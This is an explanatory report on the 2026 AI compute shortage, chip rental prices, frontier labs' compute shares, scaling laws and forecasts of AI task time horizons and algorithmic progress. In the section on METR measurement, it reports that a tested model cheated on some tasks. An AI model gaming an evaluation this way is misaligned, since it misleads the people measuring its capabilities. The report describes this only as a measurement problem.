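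Even very rich customers could not always buy as much access to AI models as they wanted. Google limited how much Meta could use its Gemini models, according to Tech Brew's *Meta's too hungry for Gemini*.

A developer that limits use may still be able to pay for more compute. Lennart Heim, a researcher who studies AI's use of compute, told Scientific American that companies preferred limits to higher prices, so that everyone could still use their products. A subscriber who uses a model ten times as much costs roughly ten times as much to serve but pays the same monthly fee. Higher prices would also have reduced demand.

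Part of the shortage came from developers' earlier caution in buying compute. *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that frontier developers said they had underestimated demand or failed to secure enough power, chips and data center space. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that losing customers for a while is better than going bankrupt by overestimating demand (Tech Brew, *The great compute crunch*, 2026). In a leaked memo, OpenAI's chief revenue officer called Anthropic's smaller purchases a "strategic misstep" (Ojha, *The Compute Crunch*), but OpenAI also ran short despite having bought more.

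Demand may continue to outgrow supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how many tokens the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce if all of them ran Kimi K2.6, a large open model. It found that this capacity was growing about 3.4-fold a year, while several rough measures of demand were growing about tenfold. The chips could produce 500 million to 20 billion tokens a second, and estimated demand was 200 million to 4 billion. Those ranges overlap, so the estimate doesn't show that demand had exceeded capacity. Capacity was lowest for requests with long inputs, which are typical of AI agents.

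### Falling rents in late 2026

Supply was still tight in early autumn. The cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17 to 21 percent from October 1, according to Scott's *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (2026). By late November rents were falling. SpaceX cut the rent for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to $10–12, as Parekh reported in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (2026). Prices on some multi-year contracts for top Nvidia chips fell by 30 to 40 percent within weeks, according to 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), which cites The Information. The Information also described a sudden surplus in *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* and suggested in *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* that some startups had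 ordered too much.

Anthropic also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, an older chip, according to 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026). Those chips amount to less than 5 percent of the compute it probably had a year earlier, and it was adding much more than it gave up. Its agreements with SpaceX will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity in December, compared with $1.25 billion a month under the first deal, according to 凤凰网科技's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026).

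Rents remain well above their spring level. Parekh puts the market rate for an H200 at $6.53 an hour in November. Tunguz's figures imply about $3.15 in late April, though the two estimates may not cover the same kinds of contract. SpaceX is asking about $5 an hour for the H200s that Anthropic gave up. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, says rents for the large clusters used to train models are still rising. He has an interest in saying so, but it could be true even if there is a surplus of small clusters.

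Memory prices are still rising while compute rents fall, which may be an early sign that money has begun to limit compute. Cailian Press (财联社) attributes weaker demand partly to higher financing costs, but it also points to the new US export rule, which left more chips for American buyers. A few weeks of price data aren't enough to separate the two causes.

Data center space may become harder to get than chips. In June, JPMorgan forecast that AI chip shipments would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. But as of May, more than 60 percent of the data centers due to open in 2027 were not yet under construction, according to another JPMorgan analysis cited by Tech Brew.

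### Did research run short too?

A developer short of inference compute loses sales, but a shortage of compute for experiments or training can slow progress at the frontier because the developer tests fewer ideas or trains smaller models.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and development and $2 billion on inference. Most of the research money went to experiments and unreleased models. Heim, citing reports from 2026, puts the research share at around 60 percent.

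With that split, OpenAI could have doubled its inference compute in 2024 by cutting research compute by 40 percent. When a developer with so much research compute turns customers away, it is at least partly choosing to protect research, so the limits of 2026 are poor evidence that research was short of compute. They also suggest that a developer short of money may behave differently from one short of chips, because it would have more reason to protect the compute that brings in revenue. No published figures show how OpenAI or Anthropic changed their split during 2026.

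Bryan Catanzaro, who leads applied deep learning research at Nvidia, told Fortune (2026) that his team's main complaint was its limited access to GPUs, and that finding more was one of his main jobs. If a research team at the company that designs the chips cannot get enough, teams elsewhere are probably short as well. But researchers can nearly always think of another experiment, so wanting more chips doesn't show how much progress they lost to the shortage.

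Google DeepMind has linked compute to results more directly. In October 2026 it reported that its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate and that one model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. It attributed that model's score to more compute and organizational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). If the extra compute helped, a shortage could leave another model below the trend, but DeepMind did not say how much each factor contributed. In an interview published in late November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, also called AI's help in building new models a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

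The public record shows no obvious slowdown. Frontier scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising by about 14 points a year through the shortages of 2025 and 2026. Scores might have risen faster with more chips, but judging that requires statistical evidence on compute and capability. Chinese developers had more severe shortages, so their progress is a separate test of whether shortages slow AI development.

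### Developers with more compute that did not lead

Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Meta owned roughly 10 percent, which was more than OpenAI rented. Neither Google nor Meta had the leading model on Epoch AI's index in September 2026, and Meta was still trying to catch up. Anthropic's cloud bill in 2025 was just over 40 percent of OpenAI's, but Anthropic had more revenue than OpenAI by the third quarter of 2026.

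xAI is an especially clear case. It built Colossus 1 in record time, but had trouble connecting it to its other data centers because of communication delays and mismatched chips, according to Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, which cites Bloomberg. xAI's parent company, SpaceX, then rented the site to Anthropic. Having a large number of chips is of limited use to a developer that cannot make them work together or lacks customers for its models.

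These cases show that compute is not enough by itself. They are weaker evidence that developers could do without it, because the compute a company owns can differ greatly from the compute its frontier lab uses. Google gives about half of its AI compute to its cloud business, and both Google and Meta use many chips to choose ads and recommend content. Epoch AI could not tell whether Google DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025.

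The differences in compute between labs are also small compared with its rate of growth. OpenAI had about two and a half times as much compute as xAI, which is a lead of roughly eight months when compute grows fourfold a year. Better methods or better management could offset that lead. All the leading developers had substantial compute in absolute terms.

### How long frontier developers can outbid other users

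OpenAI and Anthropic can increase their compute faster than the world's total grows because other companies still use most of it. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025. The estimate assumes that chips begin operating about three months after they are sold, which puts the world's operating total at 16 million H100-equivalents.

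| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share of the world total |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | just under 2 million | about 12% |
| Meta's frontier lab | about 1 million | about 6% |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | 6% or more |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 million | 4% |

The shares add up to about 40 percent. The figures for DeepMind and Meta are the least certain because they are based on the assumption that each lab uses roughly half of its parent company's chips. Everyone else uses their compute to run smaller and open models, recommend videos, generate images, and support research in fields such as biology and robotics.

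A frontier developer can take over some of that compute by paying more for it. Anthropic did this by renting Colossus 1, and AI labs have renewed leases on old H100s and H200s that would otherwise have returned to the market. Buyers who gain less from each chip then have to use smaller models or wait. Outbidding them takes time when they hold long contracts, but it doesn't require producing more chips.

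The table shows how long this could last if frontier developers quadrupled their compute every year until they used 80 percent of the world's supply. The first row is Epoch AI's own example of OpenAI and Anthropic. The second assumes that all five developers grow this fast, though some will probably grow more slowly.

| Developers that quadruple their compute each year | World compute grows 3× a year | World compute grows 2.6× a year |
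|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, starting at 20% | 4.8 years | 3.2 years |
| All five, starting at 40% | 2.4 years | 1.6 years |

Starting from the end of 2025, frontier compute can grow faster than the world's total compute until some point between mid-2027 and late 2030. After that, it can grow only about as fast as the total. If its growth fell from fourfold to 2.6-fold a year, a level of compute that would have taken three years to reach would take about four years and four months.

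Epoch AI estimates that continuing to quadruple after that would require the world to more than double its capital spending on AI every year, even as chips improve. Spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would have to grow to more than $4 trillion in 2029. Lohn and Musser made a similar argument from cost in 2022 but underestimated how much companies would spend. Josh You's forecast of a slowdown has a firmer basis, because AI spending is already close to 1 percent of world output.

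Even with flat spending, the stock of chips would grow for years, and developers could keep improving their methods.

While frontier developers can still take a larger share of compute from other buyers, a cost increase for everyone should most affect those with the least to gain from each chip. Frontier developers can outbid those buyers to make up for some of the compute they would otherwise lose. Once few such buyers are left, anything that slows chip production or data center construction will slow frontier developers' compute growth by about as much.

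## How far capability depends on growing compute

Slower compute growth slows AI progress only to the extent that better models depend on more compute. With the same methods, a larger training run clearly produces a better model. Over several years the link is harder to measure, because methods also improve and developers with successful models can afford more chips.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a regular relationship between the compute that goes into a model and how well the model performs. Researchers at OpenAI described one for language models in 2020. They measured how badly a model predicts the next word of a text, and found that this error falls as a power of training compute:

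error = k × C^(−b)

If error is proportional to training compute raised to the power −0.05, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by about 11 percent. Going from 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP brings the same proportional improvement as going from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷, but the later step takes a thousand times as much extra compute.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates that a tenfold increase in training compute raises a model's log-odds of answering a test question correctly by 0.79. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. By this estimate, a model that scores 50 percent would score 69 percent with ten times the compute, 83 percent with a hundred times and 91 percent with a thousand times.

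Steady progress therefore requires compute to keep multiplying. A developer that uses five times as much compute each year as the year before makes the same gain in capability each year. If it instead added the same amount of compute every year, its compute would grow fivefold in the first year, 1.8-fold in the second and 1.4-fold in the third, and the gains would shrink.

Larger runs also need more data. DeepMind researchers found in 2022 that a run makes the best use of its compute with about 20 tokens of text for each parameter. *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, estimates that newer designs, which use only part of the model for each token, may need 240 tokens for each parameter in use. At that ratio, a run of 5×10²⁸ FLOP would need 1,400 trillion tokens, while the largest datasets that developers had disclosed held about 40 trillion. Developers would have to use such a dataset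 about 35 times to fill the gap, but repeated text works nearly as well as new text only up to about five repetitions. Once text ran short, extra compute would improve models less unless developers used it for something else, such as training on video. Legal limits on training data would make the shortage arrive sooner.

### From compute growth to a longer time horizon

In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, the time horizon Y grows as a power of effective compute, written as training compute C times the algorithmic gain A:

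Y ∝ (A × C)^γ

They estimate γ at 0.454. Ten times the training compute, with the same methods, then makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long.

Better methods raise A. In the model, developers find them by running experiments, and each improvement can make the next one harder to find:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is experiment compute, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. Progress speeds up when methods improve too slowly to keep up with experiments, because this ratio rises, and slows when they improve too fast, so the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI and calculate that A gets halfway to its new growth rate within months.

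If training and experiment compute grow at the same rate, the two parts combine into one equation:

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

With these estimates, the multiplier is 0.89. Because it is constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so a time horizon that had doubled every seven months would double every 14. Growth rates here are logarithms of yearly factors, so half of fivefold yearly growth is about 2.2-fold, since two years of 2.2-fold growth multiply compute by about five.

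This result assumes that a shortage of researchers never limits the development of new methods. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which methods depend on both experiments and staff, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year. In that version, halving compute growth cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

Many things besides compute grew steadily between 2019 and 2025, so the trends alone are weak evidence that γ is constant. The comparison of different-sized models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families is more informative because it holds methods fixed. Meta, for example, trained Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The researchers measured the Llama models' time horizons on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does. They also inferred horizons from scores on other benchmarks.

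Researchers fitted lines to 30 data points spanning about four orders of magnitude of compute, using one shared slope but a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. After accounting for the starting levels, the shared slope explained 91 percent of the remaining variation, but the largest models fell below the line. This may be because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the largest model had too little data for its size. Correcting for this raised the figure to 95 percent.

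A curve with diminishing returns fitted slightly better, at 97 percent. Diminishing returns would make a slowdown in compute growth delay progress more, because each further step in capability would take more compute than the last. With that curve, the slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues forecast delays week-long tasks by seven years instead of two.

The comparison covers older and smaller models than those now at the frontier. Llama 3.1 405B took about 4×10²⁵ FLOP to train, less than a tenth as much as Grok 4. Neither family in the comparison consists of reasoning models.

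### The forecast for month-long tasks

To get dates from the model, Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's spending on research and training compute since 2018 from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. They used OpenAI's forecast, which The Information reported in September 2025, for the years to 2030. After that, they assumed compute growth would stay at its 2029–2030 rate and chips would keep improving as fast as before.

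AI is forecast to complete month-long tasks at a 50 percent success rate in 2033 instead of 2029. It would reach an 80 percent success rate seven years later than the trend implies. More distant milestones are delayed further because more of the progress toward them happens after compute growth slows, around 2028.

Measurements from 2026 suggest that the month-long milestone will come before most of the slowdown. In January, METR (2026) reported that, on an enlarged set of tasks, the time horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019 but every 131 days since 2023. In March, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five hours for the best model in January. Cotra had expected about 24 hours by the end of the year.

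A month of work is about 167 hours, or 3.8 doublings from the 12 hours estimated for Opus 4.6. AI would reach month-long tasks in early 2028 at one doubling every 196 days, and in mid-2027 at one every 131 days. The 95 percent confidence interval for the Opus 4.6 estimate runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even starting from 5.3 hours, AI would reach month-long tasks in autumn 2028 at the slower rate. The forecast of 2033 is therefore probably too late for the kind of task METR measures. A slowdown in 2028 would do more to delay year-long tasks, which AI would reach in about 2030 at the slower rate.

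METR may not be able to confirm when AI passes the milestone, because only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. The model's time horizon was 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still described fast progress that was becoming harder to measure.

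METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons double is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. An error of that size would shift the date when horizons reach one month by five to eight months.

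Real research work is also harder than the benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from Epoch AI's index with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. That gap is about five doublings, or roughly two to three years of progress. If "month-long tasks" means research projects, a slowdown in 2028 could still considerably delay AI's ability to complete them.

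### Newer compute plans

The 2033 date also relies on an outdated spending forecast. The Information's report put OpenAI's computing costs at $350 billion, but by July 2026 the company was telling investors to expect $856 billion. If the two figures cover the same years and chip prices have not changed, OpenAI plans to buy about 2.4 times as much compute as the model assumed. With compute doubling every year, that would put OpenAI about 15 months ahead of the earlier path. Higher memory prices have probably absorbed some of the extra spending.

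Plans for the largest single sites suggest that training compute will grow more slowly. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion data center to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, compared with 1.5 million at Colossus 2 in November 2026. Capacity at the largest site would then grow about 2.2-fold a year, less than half the recent annual growth factor for training compute. Developers can make up some of the difference by training for longer, combining several sites or giving more of their chips to one run.

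*Slowdown After 2028* estimates how long spending can sustain the growth in training compute. The computing power of the largest training systems was growing 3.55-fold a year, and their cost 2.35-fold. At that pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, which would be unaffordable, according to the post, unless AI became a transformative commercial success. Once budgets stopped growing, compute would grow only as fast as chips improved, about 1.4-fold a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase expected between 2022 and 2028 would then take another 22 years. One commenter expected growth of about 1.56-fold a year instead, because factories would keep expanding.

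### Evidence from 809 models

Mertens and colleagues approach the question with statistics rather than a model of research. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult exam questions from many subjects. They then explained each model's score, expressed in log-odds, by four things:

- its training compute
- its release period, which captures methods that spread across the whole industry
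- its developer, which captures methods that one company keeps to itself
- everything else about the model, such as its specialization or luck in training

Across all 809 models, compute explained 32 percent of the differences in scores. Its role was much larger at the frontier, where it accounted for an estimated 77 percent of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, and 88 percent for GPT-4.5, the best in the last. The abstract rounds these figures to 80 to 90 percent.

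| Source of the gain from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared algorithmic progress | +0.7 |
| The developer's own methods | +0.3 |
| Everything else about the model | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

Between the first and last periods, shared algorithmic progress had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. The periods' midpoints are about 20 months apart, so the gain was roughly 3.5-fold a year. Whitfill and colleagues get the same central estimate from time horizons, but their confidence interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

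The 80 to 90 percent figure probably overstates the role of compute. Mertens and colleagues had to rely on outside estimates for many closed models, and their figure for GPT-4.5 is about 4×10²⁷ FLOP. *Slowdown After 2028* suggests about 3×10²⁶, less than a tenth as much. With that lower figure and the same slope, compute would add 2.0 to the log-odds instead of 2.9. But when Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the outside estimates, compute was still the main source of frontier progress.

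The starting point matters even more. Llama 2 70B was the best early model in their data, but GPT-4 already existed and had used about 25 times as much compute. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, compute grew about 15-fold if the lower estimate is right. On a log scale, that increase accounts for 57 percent of the growth in effective compute, and a 7.5-fold gain from shared methods accounts for the rest.

The slope also varies with model size. Among the larger models from major developers, a tenfold increase in compute added 0.47 to the log-odds, compared with 1.10 among the smaller ones. By the same method, shared algorithmic progress among the larger models would be worth about 50 times the compute, rather than 7.5 times. That estimate is rough because it rests on only 61 models, but it shows how much the split depends on the sample.

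Compute also grew over time, so its effect is hard to separate from that of better methods. The regression can separate the two only because developers released large and small models in the same period, and it assumes that a better method helps models of every size equally. If a method worked best in very large models, the regression would overstate the importance of compute.

MMLU-Pro is only one benchmark, and it tests knowledge and reasoning rather than long tasks. On a second benchmark, of competition mathematics, compute explained slightly less of frontier performance (73 to 75 percent). Shared methods contributed more there, improving performance as much as an 11-fold increase in compute would. The data also barely cover reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training rewards its successful attempts. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, which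 depend heavily on reinforcement learning, because they had no data on the compute those models use while answering. When these models were included, frontier progress appeared less dependent on compute, though compute remained the largest factor.

### From slower compute growth to slower progress

Under the proportional model, progress slows by about 11 percent if costs that rise 20 percent a year cut a developer's annual compute growth from 5-fold to 4.2-fold. The slowdown follows from ln 4.2 / ln 5, which is 0.89.

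That figure applies if algorithmic progress slows along with compute. If methods kept improving 3.5-fold a year regardless of compute, only the progress that comes from larger training runs would slow. Larger runs account for 56 percent of the growth in effective compute when training compute grows fivefold a year. The table shows both cases, assuming that the Epoch Capabilities Index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, from an initial rate of 14 points a year.

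| Yearly growth in compute falls from 5× to | Slowdown if methods depend on compute | Slowdown if methods improve regardless | Index points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2× (costs rise 20% a year) | 11% | 6% | 12.4–13.1 |
| 2.5× (growth of chip sales) | 43% | 24% | 8.0–10.6 |
| 1.49× (spending stops growing) | 75% | 42% | 3.5–8.1 |

A percentage like this depends on how one measures capability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that no existing scale has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. In the 11 percent case, the index would have gained 62 points after five years instead of 70. The time horizon, if it had been doubling every seven months, would be about half as long as otherwise. Both results correspond to a delay of about eight months, so the delay is the more useful measure.

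Time horizons are also an uneven scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Frontier models passed the easy range before Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 50 minutes in early 2025. Some of the growth that Whitfill and colleagues attribute to compute may have come from this uneven difficulty.

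The slowdown might also take longer to appear than the model implies. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* guessed, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding compute and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve, partly because they would learn to use what they had more efficiently. If so, a shortage in 2025 or 2026 would have had little time to affect measured capability.

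### Does success attract compute?

Some of the correlation between compute and capability arises because better models earn money that pays for more chips. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a yearly rate of 8-fold in early 2026. A developer that discovers a better method sells more and then buys more compute, so an improvement that came from the method can look in the data as if it came from the compute.

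The Llama and Qwen comparison largely avoids this problem. Meta used the same methods for all three sizes of Llama 3.1, so the largest model did better because its training run was larger, not because earlier success had paid for it. With γ at 0.454 and training compute growing fivefold a year, larger runs alone would make the time horizon about 2.1 times as long each year. METR's doubling time of 196 days since 2019 means 3.6-fold growth a year, and its doubling time of 131 days since 2023 means 6.9-fold growth. On a log scale, larger runs account for about 57 percent of the growth since 2019 and 38 percent of the growth since 2023.

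The rest of the progress came mostly from better methods. Developing those methods required experiments, which need chips, so some of that progress also depended on compute. Comparing models that share the same methods cannot show how much.

### Why progress sped up with reasoning models

Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index accelerated in late 2024 from 6 to 14 points a year, but growth in training compute did not accelerate to match. If progress were strictly proportional to the growth of training compute, compute would have had to grow more than 40-fold a year instead of 5-fold.

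Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well several curves predicted four measures of progress. Three had accelerated. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted those three best, and the line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It was based on unusual machine learning tasks, with only five attempts and no outside tools. The three that accelerated consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well.

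The trend may have sped up because of better methods, or because developers began to spend compute in new ways. In the same months, they expanded reinforcement learning and longer reasoning before each answer. Both started from a small base, so they could grow much faster than total training compute. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on LessWrong, argues that this kind of boost will fade in 2026 or 2027. If reinforcement learning used 1 percent of training compute and its share grew fivefold a year, it would reach 25 percent after two years and could not grow fivefold again in the third.

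The boost had not faded by autumn 2026. The index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 166 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, just over 14 points a year. Either the new uses of compute could still grow, or the new methods had raised the rate of progress more permanently.

Anthropic's recent progress is further evidence against strict proportionality. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, but Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), progress on the company's version of the index had become 1.9 times as fast, though other calculations gave 1.1 to 2.9. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively estimated that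 AI's contribution to research might account for about 80 percent of it. The forecast by Whitfill and colleagues assumes no such acceleration, although AI systems that do research also need chips.

Faster progress from other sources shortens the delay caused by a loss of compute but does not eliminate it. If the price of compute rose by 50 percent, a developer with a fixed budget would have a third less compute to train its next model. With γ at 0.454, the model's time horizon would be about 17 percent shorter. The developer would make up that loss in about seven weeks at the rate of progress since 2019, or about five weeks at the rate since 2023. If it also had to cut its experiments by a third, and improvements in methods depended on experiments as strongly as Whitfill and colleagues assume, the delay would grow to about three months.

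## Whether better methods can replace compute

A developer that loses a third of its compute can regain its old effective compute with methods that are 1.5 times as efficient. Methods have been improving faster than that every year. But the developer would have had most of those improvements anyway, and would have used them on more chips. Better methods cancel the loss only if the shortage leads developers to find more improvements than they otherwise would have. Developers will find fewer if the shortage leaves researchers without enough compute to run the experiments they need.

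### Getting more from each chip

Changes to a model's architecture, the layout of the calculations inside it, can save compute. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, so the model can have far more parameters for the same number of operations. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, estimate that this design makes training about seven times as efficient. The chips still have to hold every parameter in memory, so the saving is smaller when memory is expensive. Sparse attention reduces the number of comparisons between tokens. A standard model compares each token with all the earlier ones, which takes about 50 million comparisons for a text of 10,000 tokens. Comparing each token with only about 100 others takes about a million.

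Lower precision means storing numbers with fewer bits. An Nvidia H100 performs about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the numbers take up half the memory. Rounding errors grow, so developers keep the calculations most sensitive to them at higher precision. These savings will also run out, because a developer that has gone from 16 bits to 4 can halve the bit count only twice more, down to 1.

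Better data lets a model learn more from each token. Andrej Karpathy matched GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, on one benchmark with fewer than 30 billion tokens of educational web text, according to *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*. The original probably took about 100 billion, including many repeats. Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger model's outputs, can save even more compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of a larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of its training compute. Someone has to train the larger model first, so distillation helps developers who follow the frontier more than those who lead it. Good data is also expensive. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it, including practice environments for reinforcement learning.

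Many of these methods also make finished models cheaper to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that the compute open models needed to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions fell about 3.2-fold a year, after allowing for cheaper hardware. Prices for a fixed level of performance fell much faster, by 9- to 900-fold a year depending on the task. One reason is that developers use extra compute in training to make a model cheaper to run. Cutting inference compute tenfold this way takes roughly 10 to 100 times as much training compute, so it is worthwhile only for a model with many users.

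### How fast methods improve

According to Epoch AI, published estimates of the yearly gain in training efficiency range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Anson Ho, who reviewed them, guesses about 10-fold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed about 4-fold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026).

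The estimates vary partly because they measure different things. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examines how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. It looked at models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given level with less compute than any earlier model, and found that the compute needed fell 16- to 60-fold a year. Developers of such models can learn from better ones, through distillation or by copying published methods, but a developer at the frontier has no better model to learn from.

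Estimates over longer periods are lower. Ho and colleagues compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell about 2.8-fold a year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct that rate from individual innovations but could account for only 2.1-fold a year.

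| Source | What it measures | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | Training small models on fixed data, 2019–2026 | 1.6× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known innovations, 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8× |
| Estimate cited by Tadepalli | Running open models, 2024–2025 | 3.2× |
| Ho's guess for Epoch AI | All training, including reinforcement learning | 10× |
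| MIRI | Matching an existing capability, 2023–2025 | 16–60× |

The data are also poor. Developers seldom publish their training compute, and benchmarks become too easy within a few years. Some estimates come from fitting a line to a handful of models, which has occasionally produced implausible figures of 30,000-fold or more a year. Ho and colleagues assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, and Parker Whitfill has argued that dropping this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times slower. No estimate fully captures reinforcement learning, because there is little public data on how much compute it uses.

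The safest estimate seems to be that better methods make the initial training of a frontier model 2 to 4 times as efficient each year. Reinforcement learning probably adds to that gain, but nobody outside the leading developers can say how much.

### What it takes to invent a method

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much compute researchers need to find a new method. Barnett listed 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two open models, and added up the compute for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. The experiments for nine of them took almost no operations, because these innovations do the same calculation more efficiently and their inventors did not need to train whole models to test them. Some of those nine still needed a lot of hardware. For example, ZeRO, which splits training across many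 chips, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible under a cap of eight H100 chips, and about half under a cap on total operations set at the amount used to train GPT-2. The transformer, the architecture behind almost all current language models, was among the innovations that used the least compute. Its inventors used a single machine with eight older Nvidia chips and about 4×10¹⁹ operations in total. Eight H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed could repeat all of those experiments in about three and a half hours.

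Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But the count covers only published experiments, so it leaves out failed ideas and early trials, which may have used far more compute than the successes. It also leaves out most of the later work needed to prove that a method still helps in a much larger model, and everything that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep secret. On the other hand, the count may overstate how many innovations a cap would have blocked, because researchers could have run smaller experiments or let them run longer.

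The compute needed to develop new methods is rising quickly. Among innovations that used a significant number of operations, that number grew 2.5-fold a year, and the hardware needed for all of them grew 2.1-fold. If those trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s. That is more than most university labs can get but less than 0.1 percent of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. A frontier developer that lost a third of its compute could still test any single idea of this size, but it would test fewer ideas and try fewer of the promising ones in a large model.

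### Gains that appear only at scale

A method can take little compute to invent and still need a lot of it to be useful. Sanderson and colleagues distinguish innovations that help at any scale from those that help mainly in large training runs. They place the transformer in the second group and estimate that it cut the compute needed for machine translation 20- to 50-fold. In their tests on small models, combining methods that work at any scale produced up to a 3.5-fold gain. The scale-dependent methods made the smallest models worse and had little net effect on the larger ones.

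Gundlach and colleagues trained a small transformer with and without its newer features to measure how much each had improved efficiency. Most had improved it less than twofold. With all its features, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older architecture that processes text one token at a time. Multiplying the separate gains would have given a larger figure, 21.7 times.

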